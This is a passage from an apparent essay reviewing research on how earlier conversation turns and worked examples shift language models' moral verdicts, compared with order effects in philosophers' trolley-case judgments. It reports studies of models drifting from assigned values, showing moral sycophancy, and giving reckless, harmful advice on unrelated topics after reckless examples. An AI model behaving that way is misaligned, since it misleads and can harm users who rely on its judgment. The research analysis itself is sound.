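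*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to moral judgment. Its ten scenarios set independence against security, or concern for others against personal power. A simulated user talked to one of three open models for ten turns. The researchers tracked the gap between the two competing values using a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity which values it is expressing.

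The gap changed even when neither side had instructions to favour a value. In Qwen3-14B, it moved 0.87 standard deviations towards security in one set of scenarios and 0.97 towards concern for others in a second. In Llama 3.1 70B, it moved 0.50 towards independence in the first set and hardly moved in the second. Some of this may reflect a change of subject rather than of values, because the researchers wrote the user's first message and a model improvised the rest. The probe is only moderately accurate, and nobody checked its scores in these conversations against human judgments.

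In other runs, the researchers steered the model towards one value while the user pushed for the opposite one. The value the model favoured by default came out ahead on average in 39 of 48 comparisons. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias determines the outcome. A simpler explanation may be that the two pushes are about equally strong and cancel out, leaving the model roughly where it started.

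Qwen also followed its instruction much less well after the first reply. When told to favour independence against a user who favoured security, it scored 2.10 in its first reply but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second reply onwards. A test of only the first reply would have greatly overestimated how well the instruction worked.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift over a long conversation settles around an equilibrium instead of growing with each turn. They also argue that reminders of the original goal can reduce it.

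The researchers measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In the other, models played shop or airline customers with a fixed goal.

If *D* is the distance from the reference at one turn, the researchers fit

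change in *D* by the next turn = *a* + *bD*

A negative *b* means that large distances tend to shrink. The expected change is zero at the estimated equilibrium, *D* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B on the rewriting task, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the estimated equilibrium was 20.4.

A negative *b* is weak evidence that something pulls the model back. If the distance at each turn were a random draw around a fixed average, unaffected by the turn before, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one. In a long series, the fit would then give a *b* of −1 and explain half of the variation. Without reminders, *b* was −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.96 for GPT-4.1, and the fit explained 49% of the variation for both models. These results look like random variation around a constant level. They support the claim that distance did not keep growing over eight turns, but they don't show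 that a model that had drifted would come back.

The evidence on reminders is mixed. On the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. Results were better on the customer task, where they reduced the average distance by 6% to 12% and raised another model's quality ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

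### From bullet points to moral verdicts

There is some direct evidence that a model's moral position levels off during a long conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of a model discuss controversial topics for 20 turns without assigned sides. After each turn, the model filled in a questionnaire about its stance. Stances settled at a different level for each model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. For example, Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed slightly opposed.

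Ko and Geiping paired different models and gave them opposing sides. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality, though some GPT models assigned to oppose a claim came to support it. Grok held its position.

Drift that levels off is less reassuring for a moral verdict than for a formatting rule, because it can still reverse the verdict. Suppose a model approves of diverting the trolley with probability 0.8, and a user's arguments move that probability towards 0.3, closing half the remaining gap each turn. The probability falls to 0.55, then 0.43, then 0.36. The drift is bounded, as Dongre and colleagues would predict, but by the second turn the model is more likely to disapprove than approve.

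Reminders are also harder to apply to moral dilemmas, because a dilemma doesn't come with an instruction like "Use three bullet points" that defines a correct answer. Repeating the facts of the case seems harmless, but repeating the model's earlier verdict could make it more consistent simply by pushing it towards that answer, whether or not the answer was sound.

Liscio and colleagues came closest to testing reminders about values. In some runs, a separate model checked for drift from the assigned value and added a corrective instruction if it found any. When both the user and the instructions favoured personal power, an ordinary instruction had lost its effect on Llama 3.1 8B by the seventh turn, but with reminders the effect lasted all ten turns. In the scenarios about independence and security, reminders made little difference to how far the two Llama models drifted back towards independence.

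The studies of argument also don't show how long a changed verdict lasts, because they measure it during the argument or straight afterwards. A researcher could have a user argue a model out of its verdict on Switch, spend twenty turns on recipes or spreadsheets, and then ask about Switch again. A control conversation of the same length, without the argument, would show how much of any remaining change came from length alone. The researcher could measure the verdict repeatedly by asking the final question in a separate copy of each conversation, which would keep the model's answers out of the text it reads later.

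## Why do earlier cases in a prompt change later verdicts?

A language model produces each new token from all the text before it, with no change to its weights. This in-context conditioning lets a model follow instructions and pick up a task from a few solved examples, and carryover between dilemmas is presumably a by-product. But conditioning alone doesn't explain why an earlier verdict against Push should make a model harsher on Switch, or predict whether the order of the two cases will matter on average.

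### Guessing what kind of judge is answering

One explanation starts from how models learn. Training documents are coherent, so an essay that begins by condemning every killing will probably continue to do so. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer hidden features of a document, such as the essay's moral stance, from the text so far. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that models learn from examples in a prompt in the same way, by inferring the hidden feature that the examples share.

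For moral dilemmas, the hidden feature could be a disposition, meaning a pattern of verdicts that some judge might give. Write *x* for the new case, *y* for the verdict on it, *C* for the earlier text and *t* for a disposition. Then

P(*y* | *x*, *C*) = Σₜ P(*y* | *x*, *t*) P(*t* | *C*)

The model's verdict is an average of the verdicts that different dispositions would produce, weighted by how likely each disposition is given the earlier text. Earlier cases affect the verdict only by changing those weights.

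Suppose there are two dispositions, and the model starts with equal weight on each:

| Disposition | Accepts Switch | Accepts Push |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With nothing else in the conversation, the model accepts Switch with probability 0.775 and Push with probability 0.425. Now suppose the conversation already contains Push and the verdict "wrong":

1. A lenient judge rejects Push with probability 0.2, and a strict one with probability 0.95.
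2. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the lenient disposition falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.174, and the weight on the strict one rises to 0.826.
3. The model now accepts Switch with probability 0.174 × 0.95 + 0.826 × 0.6 = 0.661.

If the earlier verdict on Push was "permissible" instead, the probability for Switch rises to 0.929. Both changes are assimilation, meaning that the later verdict moves toward the earlier one. Explaining them doesn't require lingering horror, a wish to be consistent, or the causal-path transfer that Wiegmann and Waldmann propose for people.

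### Carryover without an order effect

In the example, the rejected Push lowers approval of Switch by 11 points. It is tempting to conclude that Switch will do worse after Push than alone, but if the model samples its own verdict on Push, it won't. The model accepts Push in 42.5% of runs and rejects it in the other 57.5%, so the average for Switch is

0.425 × 0.929 + 0.575 × 0.661 = 0.775

which is exactly where it started. Push behaves the same way after Switch. Its probability is 0.510 if the model accepted Switch and 0.133 if it didn't, and the average is again 0.425. The two verdicts are linked within each conversation, yet order makes no difference over many conversations. Kang's repetition model is different in this respect, because there the model repeats a verdict regardless of what it reveals about the next one, and the averages move.

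In a survey, too, strict people tend to reject both cases and lenient people to accept both, but asking about Push first doesn't make anyone stricter. The drop in approval that Wiegmann and colleagues found must therefore have another cause.

The balance holds only if the first verdict is "permissible" as often as the model's own probabilities imply. A fixed exemplar, which is a worked case with its verdict already filled in, removes that balance. If every prompt contains Push marked "wrong", every run gives 0.661 for Switch, and there are no runs with Push marked "permissible" to offset it.

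Lowering the temperature also breaks the balance, because the model then gives its more likely answer too often. The table shows the acceptance rates for the same two dispositions.

| Temperature | Switch alone | Switch after Push | Push alone | Push after Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 86% | 35% | 48% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 0, the model always rejects Push when it comes first. Its probability of accepting Switch is then 0.661, still above one half, so it accepts Switch. When Switch comes first, the model always accepts it, which raises the probability of accepting Push to 0.510 and reverses the verdict on Push. A researcher who tested only at temperature 0 would report a complete reversal in a model that shows no order effect at temperature 1. The reversal would also be in the wrong case, since in people the order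 changes verdicts on Switch.

An order effect can also arise when a verdict's weight depends on its position. Suppose the conversation contains two earlier verdicts on cases just like Push, one "permissible" and one "wrong". If both count equally, the model accepts Switch with probability 0.870 in either order. If the older verdict counts only half as much (the ratio of its probabilities under the two dispositions is raised to the power ½), the result is a recency effect, with a probability of 0.908 when "permissible" came last and 0.760 when "wrong" came last.

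Finally, the text of Push may shift the weight the model gives to different sorts of judge, even before any verdict on the case. A prompt about pushing a man off a footbridge resembles text from a philosophy class, so the model may give more weight to a different sort of judge than it would in an ordinary chat.

The account may be too flexible, because someone who can choose the dispositions freely can fit any link between two verdicts. It can even describe contrast, if one disposition accepts the first case and rejects the second, as a recruiter who prefers the first of two candidates would. The most useful part of the account is therefore its prediction about averages, which could turn out to be false.

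### Do real models keep the average fixed?

Letting a model generate some of the missing data first should not change its later predictions on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) shows that a model has this property if it treats the order of its observations as irrelevant.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property on models up to GPT-4 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In the simplest experiment, a model was given 50 results of something like a biased coin and generated either 25 or 100 more. When generating 25 results, most models kept the average close to where it should be, with GPT-4 the main exception. The average was off more often when they generated 100. On a task about whether patients had a symptom and a disease, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated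 the property even over a short run.

Accumulation may explain part of the difference between short and long runs. A model with a 1% chance of straying at each step has a 22% chance of straying within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A conversation with two dilemmas has only one step, so the short runs are the better guide. However, Falck and colleagues suspect that training to follow instructions, which chat models also get, made the GPT models worse at this. Results from coin tosses also may not carry over to moral dilemmas. Running the basic four-condition design at temperature 1 would test the prediction on dilemmas directly.

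Falck and colleagues call a failure of this kind an "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its predictions by querying itself, without receiving new data. That description is fair for coin tosses but may not be for moral judgment, since thinking through a problem can improve an answer without any new facts.

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, when it is acceptable to break a rule, for example by jumping a queue because you urgently need sugar for your diabetes. When asked directly, the model almost always stuck to the rule. The researchers then had it first answer a series of questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose, and left those answers in the prompt. Its score for matching majority human opinion (F1, where 100 is perfect) rose from 54 to 64, and the share of its errors that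 came from following the rule too strictly fell from 99% to 67%.

The model's own words changed its verdicts, mostly for the better. The reason is less clear, because its separate answers about a rule's purpose were hardly more accurate than random guesses. Similarly, if judging Push leads a model to write about using a person as a means, and it then identifies the same issue in Switch, the average verdict may change because the model has reasoned further.

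### Copying the recent pattern

A simpler explanation is that models copy earlier answers. Interpretability researchers have found components called induction heads, which match the current text to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If the last question ended with "Verdict:" and the answer was "wrong", then "wrong" becomes more likely the next time "Verdict:" appears, whatever the case is about. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this mechanism and hidden-feature inference among the leading explanations of how models learn from a prompt.

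Research on few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the real question, gives copying some support. Studies from 2022 onwards found that a model's predictions depended on the examples' meaning and also on their order, labels and layout, most of which should have little effect on ideal inference. But this evidence does not clearly separate copying from inference, because Xie and colleagues also found sensitivity to example order in the artificial dataset they built to demonstrate inference.

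Changing what the labels mean between cases would separate the two explanations. If "B" means "wrong" in the question about Push and "permissible" in the question about Switch, a model that copies the letter will approve of Switch more often after answering "B" to Push, while a model that infers a strict judge will approve of it less often. Kang found that swapping letters sometimes reversed an order effect in a small model, which suggests that labels at least contribute to the effect there.

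Long runs of identical answers are harder to interpret. The two models that always chose the neutral option after Sandhan and colleagues' false history may have copied the earlier answers, or they may have inferred that the respondent always chooses the middle option.

### Old habits as geometry

*Old Habits Die Hard* looks for carryover inside the model. The researchers ran conversations of 20 alternating turns and labelled each reply by whether it showed a certain behaviour, such as refusal or sycophancy. They then took two measurements:

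1. They added the probability that the behaviour is present given that it was present in the previous reply to the probability that it is absent given that it was absent. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference, and 2 if the model never changes.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the start of each answer. They averaged it separately for replies with and without the behaviour and measured the angle between the two averages.

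Across three open models, the sum averaged 1.31, with values close to 1.6 for refusals and about 1.1 for hallucinations. The angles followed the same ranking, at 34° to 67° for refusals and 6° to 14° for hallucinations, and the correlation between angle and sum was 0.78. When a model changed its behaviour from one reply to the next, its internal activity turned through only 77% of the full angle on average, as if part of the old state remained. The researchers call this a geometric trap.

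The immediately preceding turn had by far the most influence, but the two turns before it also had some. Carryover also depended on the topic. Shuffling the questions so that neighbours were unrelated reduced the sum to 1.06 but hardly changed the angles.

The main figures probably exaggerate carryover. In the original conversations, each question followed the one most similar to it. Two similar harmful requests are likely to get two refusals even in separate sessions, so some of the persistence comes from the similarity between questions, and shuffling them would remove that part. The test that held the question fixed, on one Llama model, is a better guide. Carryover was still present in that test but much smaller, with sums of 1.17 and 1.05 on the two sets of refusal questions and 1.20 and 1.13 on the two sets of sycophancy questions.

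Shuffling is also evidence against the idea that the angle causes the trapping, since the angle remained when the persistence nearly vanished. The geometry may instead be where a model stores its current guess about how it is supposed to behave, in which case the geometric explanation is compatible with the inference one. A sum above 1 also doesn't imply an order effect. In the example with two dispositions, the equivalent sum for Push followed by Switch is 0.929 + 0.339 = 1.27, but the average for Switch doesn't change.

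Results for the commercial models in the study were mixed. The sum was 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5 when users hesitantly offered a correct answer, and 1.05 and 0.99 when users confidently offered a wrong one.

None of these conversations contained moral dilemmas. If the pattern also holds for dilemmas, an unrelated case placed between Push and Switch should weaken carryover considerably. Inference with equal weights predicts no weakening, because a case that reveals nothing about the judge does not change the weights.

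### Bad advice that spreads

Copying and inference differ most clearly when the new question is unrelated to the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. They presented the same advice either as solved examples, with each question followed by its reckless answer, or as excerpts from documents to consult.

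The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often after the solved examples than after the excerpts, which produced almost none. The rate was higher for all ten sets of examples in both subjects. It was also higher on the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime, where the rates for the financial material were 28.6% after the solved examples and 1.1% after the excerpts. For instance, when a user asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that had seen reckless examples told them to cut off their existing social support.

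Eight reckless replies are good evidence that the speaker is reckless, and a reckless speaker gives bad advice about loneliness too. A model can therefore produce that answer by inferring the speaker's disposition, but not by copying a label. The same sentences in a document are little evidence of who is answering now. This explanation also fits the finding that question-and-answer layout alone had no effect when the researchers marked the pairs as someone else's case or as examples to avoid.

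Liu and colleagues are more cautious. They found that the effect required both harmful content and a cue to continue in the same manner, and they note that ordinary instruction-following would also predict this. A model could treat eight examples as a request for a ninth without inferring anything about a character.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller version of the effect, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none, and several open models didn't show it consistently even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the financial examples had the most influence when there were two to eight of them, and less in longer prompts, where the model refused more often. A simple version of inference would predict the reverse, since more examples provide more evidence. Training against harmful answers presumably limits the examples' influence, which the formula doesn't account for.

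For moral dilemmas, this suggests that it matters whether the model has judged Push itself or only read about it. A verdict of "wrong" in the model's own turn could affect its judgment of Switch more than the same verdict in a quoted newspaper column.

### What worked examples do to moral verdicts

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) directly measured how worked examples affect moral judgment. The researchers gave Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google, four examples before each question. These were either random examples from the same kind of material or targeted ones. For dilemmas, the targeted examples covered different framings, and for requests for advice, they showed answers that avoided simply siding with the user.

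The researchers were mainly interested in a form of extra training in which the model argued about 156 dilemmas from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky and was rewarded when it judged its own arguments to be good. The table compares all four versions.

| Measure | No examples | Four random examples | Four targeted examples | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options are reversed, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
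| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 48.8% | 26.8% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 81.4% | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| Clear dilemmas called irresolvable, out of 587 | 5 | 103 | 32 | 3 |

The second row is a test of moral sycophancy. The model reads about a conflict from each person's side separately and fails if it agrees with both.

Any four examples made the model much less sensitive to option order, but only the targeted ones reduced sycophancy. Random examples made sycophancy slightly worse, which suggests that consistency under reordering is not a sign of sound judgment. Similarly, extra training halved the flips but left sycophancy almost unchanged, and the model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

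Even the gain in consistency is smaller than it seems. A model that calls a dilemma ambiguous in both orders avoids a flip. With random examples, the model recognised 30.3% of ambiguous dilemmas as ambiguous, up from 16.0%. That increase could account for the whole fall in flips if the added "ambiguous" answers replaced unstable ones. With targeted examples, the figure rose only to 22.1%, which could account for at most half the fall. On clear dilemmas, random examples raised the flip rate from 1.2% to 4.4%. The model also answered at temperature 0.7, so some flips in every column are probably due to chance.

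The figures for accepting the user's framing call for even more caution because the small model, run without examples, scored the replies. It found that 5.2% of the replies given without examples accepted the framing, but a larger Gemma model put that figure at 54.3%. The larger model didn't rescore the replies given after examples. The rise from 5.2% to 81.4% after examples is so large that I would be surprised if none of it were real, but its true size is unknown.

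The random examples made the model far more direct, cutting the share of indirect replies to advice posts from 25.5% to 1.0%. Four examples on any subject can make a model answer more firmly, whether it copies the form of the answers or infers that they come from a decisive adviser. But to resist the user's side of the story, the model seems to need examples that show such resistance. These results come from one small model, and four examples may affect larger models more or less.

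De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also found that consistency on dilemmas did not carry over to comparing written arguments. After the extra training, the model changed its verdict on dilemmas less often, but reversing the order of two arguments changed which one it preferred in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

### Precedents and stated policies

Some people want earlier cases to change later verdicts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a research programme that would guide models with a collection of decided cases, much as common law guides judges. Its supporters argue that people can often agree about a particular case when they can't agree on a principle, and that a model may extrapolate from features the cases share more predictably than it applies an abstract rule. This works only if a precedent's influence depends on its relevance and not on its position in the prompt.

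Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, avoid the problem by showing the model only one precedent at a time. Their system finds the 15 past decisions most similar to a new case and uses a separate prompt for each to have the model judge whether that decision applies. The decisions that apply determine the outcome. Chen and Zhang tested the system on removing Reddit comments and rating toxicity, and measured accuracy as agreement with the group's own past judgments. In four of five communities or groups, accuracy was 21 to 33 percentage points higher than when the model was given written guidelines.

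That is good evidence for precedents, but not for in-context conditioning, since no precedent could affect how the model read the next. Chen and Zhang also had people do the same tasks, and their results suggest that exposure alone does little. In four of the five groups, people who saw the precedents and then decided freely did no better than people with guidelines, though the comparison could easily have missed small gains. People did better when the precedents they had selected determined the decision. Chen and Zhang couldn't test a model that saw all the precedents and then decided freely, because the precedents wouldn't fit in its context window. That limit no longer applies.

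*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gives the model the five most similar precedents at once, which is closer to how most software would use them. In some conditions, the model can choose only among the rules broken in those precedents, so the precedents change the available answers as well as the evidence. The benchmark therefore includes a comparison that adds precedents but keeps the full list of rules. Anyone using such a system for moral verdicts should also shuffle the five precedents, because similarity ranking tends to put the same kind of case in the same position every time.

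The alternative is to tell the model which disposition to adopt. In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) propose putting an ethical policy, meaning a ranking of moral principles, in the prompt. In their example, Monica did most of the work on a research paper, and her sick friend Aisha asks to be listed as first author to help her get into a PhD programme. ChatGPT said that Monica should refuse. When the prompt said that Monica values the well-being of others above professional duty, ChatGPT said that she might consider agreeing, but it still went on to argue for keeping the credit.

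A policy can be more or less specific. "Loyalty over impartiality" leaves a lot open, "loyalty towards a friend over professional impartiality" leaves less, and a policy that names Aisha and the norms of scientific publishing practically decides the case. Rao and colleagues want a model to say it can't resolve a dilemma when the policy is too vague. In their small experiment, GPT-4 followed policies almost perfectly, while GPT-3 and ChatGPT often applied their own values instead.

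Stated policies can also help test competing explanations of carryover. Suppose a policy such as "always save the greater number" makes the model 99% sure of the lenient disposition from the earlier example. The model should accept Switch with probability 0.947, and a rejected Push earlier in the conversation should lower that only to 0.934, a drop of about one percentage point instead of 11. If the drop stays large, the model's inference about what kind of judge it is supposed to be can't fully explain the carryover, and copying becomes the more likely explanation.

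## Does order sensitivity show that philosophers lack moral expertise?

Philosophers often treat their intuitive verdicts on cases as evidence. In an example from Thomson, a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. Most people find this wrong, and critics of utilitarianism count that verdict against any theory that recommends the killing. But lay people's verdicts often depend on which case came first, and a verdict that depends on order is poor evidence.

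The usual answer is the expertise defence, which holds that lay people's unstable intuitions don't discredit those of trained philosophers. Ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about infinite sets, and nobody distrusts mathematicians because of it. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, credits this comparison to Kirk Ludwig. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that the defence makes two empirical claims: that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's, and that irrelevant factors affect philosophers' intuitions less.

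Experiments on professional philosophers count against the second claim, at least for trolley cases. They provide much less evidence about whether philosophers have other kinds of expertise, such as knowing which of their intuitions to trust.

### Three groups, three kinds of case

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with graduate degrees in the subject, academics from other fields, and people outside academia. Everyone judged pairs of cases in varying order. The pairs were of three kinds:

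- Double effect: Push and Switch, and similar pairs. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.
- Action and omission: for example, snatching a life vest from a drowning person, or failing to offer one's own.
- Moral luck: for example, a drunk driver who hits a tree, or one who hits a girl.

The main measure was the share of people who gave both cases in a pair the same rating on a seven-point scale. Among philosophers, 54% rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. The table shows how many percentage points this share shifted with order in each group. The figures for the life vest pair and a similar pair about oxygen come from Demaree-Cotton.

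| Group | Push and Switch | Life vest | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| Academics in other fields | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Philosophers | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 25 | 21 | 9 (not significant) |

Training made no consistent difference. The ethicists' figures are the least certain because only 91 ethicists took part. Order mattered less for moral luck. Across all groups, it moved the share by eight points in one set of cases and four in another.

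### From cases to principles

After judging the cases, the participants judged general principles. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a moral luck pair also favoured treating cases alike or treating them differently, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among ethicists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

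By then everyone had read the same cases, so they all had the same information. Schwitzgebel concludes that in such cases philosophers show their skill mainly by finding principles to fit verdicts they have already reached. Someone who thinks that principles should come from verdicts on cases may accept this method, but if order has distorted the verdicts, the principles will be distorted too.

The order effect was less uniform than the largest gap suggests. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that the order of moral luck cases would affect endorsement of a principle about means and side effects. Whichever order they saw, 38% of ethicists endorsed the principle about luck and 56% endorsed the one about acts and omissions.

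### More time and more familiarity

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop, a version of the trapdoor case. Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

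Switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 7 is the worst. Reflection lowered the share of people who gave both cases the same rating from 54% to 39%, but did not detectably reduce the effect of order. The effect was also no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who claimed a stable opinion on them, or the 20% who claimed expertise.

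The study's results are more compatible with a benefit of training than its title suggests. If half of each group saw each order, the published subgroup figures imply that order moved the share of equal ratings from about 39% to 53% among philosophers and from about 33% to 60% among the others. The smaller shift among philosophers could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and in 2012 their shift had been slightly larger than other people's. Average ratings of Switch also showed no sign that order affected philosophers less. If training does help, specialising in ethics doesn't seem to be the reason, because the share of equal ratings rose from 26% to 56% among ethics specialists and only from 42% to 52% among other philosophers.

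The comparisons among philosophers also had low statistical power. According to the published power figures, each had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the odds ratio for order was roughly three to five times as large in one subgroup as in the other. Order roughly doubled the odds of an equal rating among philosophers as a whole, so the comparisons could have missed a difference even if order had no effect on those with stable opinions. But order probably did affect them, because order effects tended to be larger among philosophers who claimed familiarity, stability or expertise.

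The earlier result about principles did not replicate. 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the new questionnaire put two unrelated problems between the trolley cases and the principles. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original, too few to settle whether the earlier result was real. That result is therefore weak evidence that order effects shape philosophers' theories.

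One of those unrelated problems came from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the questionnaire described the outcomes of such problems as deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it described them as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. This is an effect of wording rather than order, and philosophers were no less susceptible to it than other academics.

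### How much error does an order effect prove?

If a question has one right answer, an order effect sets a minimum on how often people are wrong. Suppose the share of people who accept a claim is *p*₁ in one order and *p*₂ in the other.

1. If the claim is true, the people who reject it are wrong, so the error rates are 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂.
2. If the claim is false, the people who accept it are wrong, so the error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂.
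3. Either way, the two error rates differ by |*p*₁ − *p*₂|. Neither can be below zero, so the larger is at least |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.
4. The average error over the two orders is therefore at least |*p*₁ − *p*₂| / 2.

Judging by their ratings, 54% of philosophers accepted that Push and Switch are morally equivalent when they saw the cases in one order, and 73% did in the other. This 19-point difference implies an average error rate of at least 9.5%, because anyone whose answer depends on the order is wrong in one of the two orders. Experts who are wrong about one time in ten might still be worth consulting.

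The bound is this low because it allows for everyone being right in one of the orders, but philosophers disagreed in both. Their average error is (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2, or 63.5%, if the claim is false, and 36.5% if it is true. So at least 36.5% of the verdicts were wrong either way. The table compares this figure with the bound from order alone.

| Claim and group | Accept it, in each order | Minimum error from order alone | Minimum error from both shares |
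|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equivalent, philosophers, 2012 | 54%, 73% | 9.5% | 36.5% |
| Push or Drop is equivalent to Switch, ethics specialists, 2015 | 26%, 56% | 15% | 41% |
| Act and omission are equivalent (life vest), ethicists, 2012 | 17%, 38% | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| Doctrine of double effect, philosophers, 2012, both pairs reordered | 28%, 70% | 21% | 49% |
| Doctrine of double effect, philosophers, 2015 | 59%, 62% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

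Ordinary disagreement accounts for much of the last column. In 2015, order hardly changed whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, but about four in ten disagreed with the rest about it, so at least that many must have been wrong.

An order effect still adds to the challenge from disagreement. A philosopher who knows only that others disagree with her can maintain that her own side has the expertise. But if 19 in every 100 philosophers would have given a different verdict had the questionnaire started with the other case, she has to ask whether she is one of them, and she may not be able to tell from her confidence in her verdict.

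This reasoning applies only if the question has a right answer. A philosopher who thinks the trolley problem has none can reject the bound, but can't then claim to be an expert at finding the answer.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

Demaree-Cotton accepts that order and wording affect moral intuitions but denies that this makes them unreliable. She argues against the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who holds that framing effects leave intuitions unjustified without independent support. She replies that an intuition is unreliable only if there is a high enough chance that the framing determined it. She estimates that chance by comparing the share of people who call an act right under each framing. If 90% call it right under one framing and 20% under another, the framing determined about 70% of the verdicts.

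In the experiments she reviews, including the 2012 study of philosophers, about 80% of verdicts on average would have stayed the same. She counts only significant effects, which if anything exaggerates the problem. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of being false, well above the roughly 20% of verdicts that would have changed.

Her case about error from order alone is stronger than she makes it. A verdict that changes with order is wrong in only one of the two orders, so a 20-point difference guarantees an average error of just 10%. Publication bias may also have inflated the differences. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 146 experiments on describing the same outcome positively or negatively, found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias.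 If opinions follow a normal curve, those figures correspond to shifts of about 20 and 9 points for a verdict on which people are evenly split. The meta-analysis doesn't cover order effects, but journals have the same reasons to favour striking results about order.

However, Demaree-Cotton's 80% figure measures stability, and a verdict can be stable but wrong. McDonald and colleagues argue more generally that psychology can show that a process is unreliable, by finding that irrelevant factors change its results, but can't show that it is reliable. Small order effects therefore remove one objection to philosophers' intuitions but don't provide evidence of expertise.

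The difference between two groups also measures only the average shift, so it can hide verdicts that move in opposite directions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing different people can't by itself accurately measure how much framing affects judgment. They instead tested the same people under both framings, which requires its own baseline for how much people's verdicts change when the framing stays the same.

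Small influences can also add up. If three independent influences each determine 20% of verdicts, together they determine about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility herself and says that nobody has tested how such influences combine. Errors also accumulate when an argument relies on several cases. If a philosopher judges each of four cases correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four verdicts are right only about 66% of the time.

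Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if people mostly keep the same intuitions, we must still account for how framing changes the strength of those intuitions. Philosophers often weigh one intuition against another, so a weaker intuition about Switch could change which theory they prefer.

Demaree-Cotton's most persuasive point is that these experiments use strange and difficult cases. Research outside ethics suggests that framing affects strongly held attitudes less, and nobody expects the order of questions to change a philosopher's view of torturing a child for fun. This is a good reply to Sinnott-Armstrong, who wants to draw conclusions about moral intuitions in general. It does less to defend philosophers who use trolley cases to choose between theories, because order does affect judgments about those cases.

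### Do the tests measure expertise?

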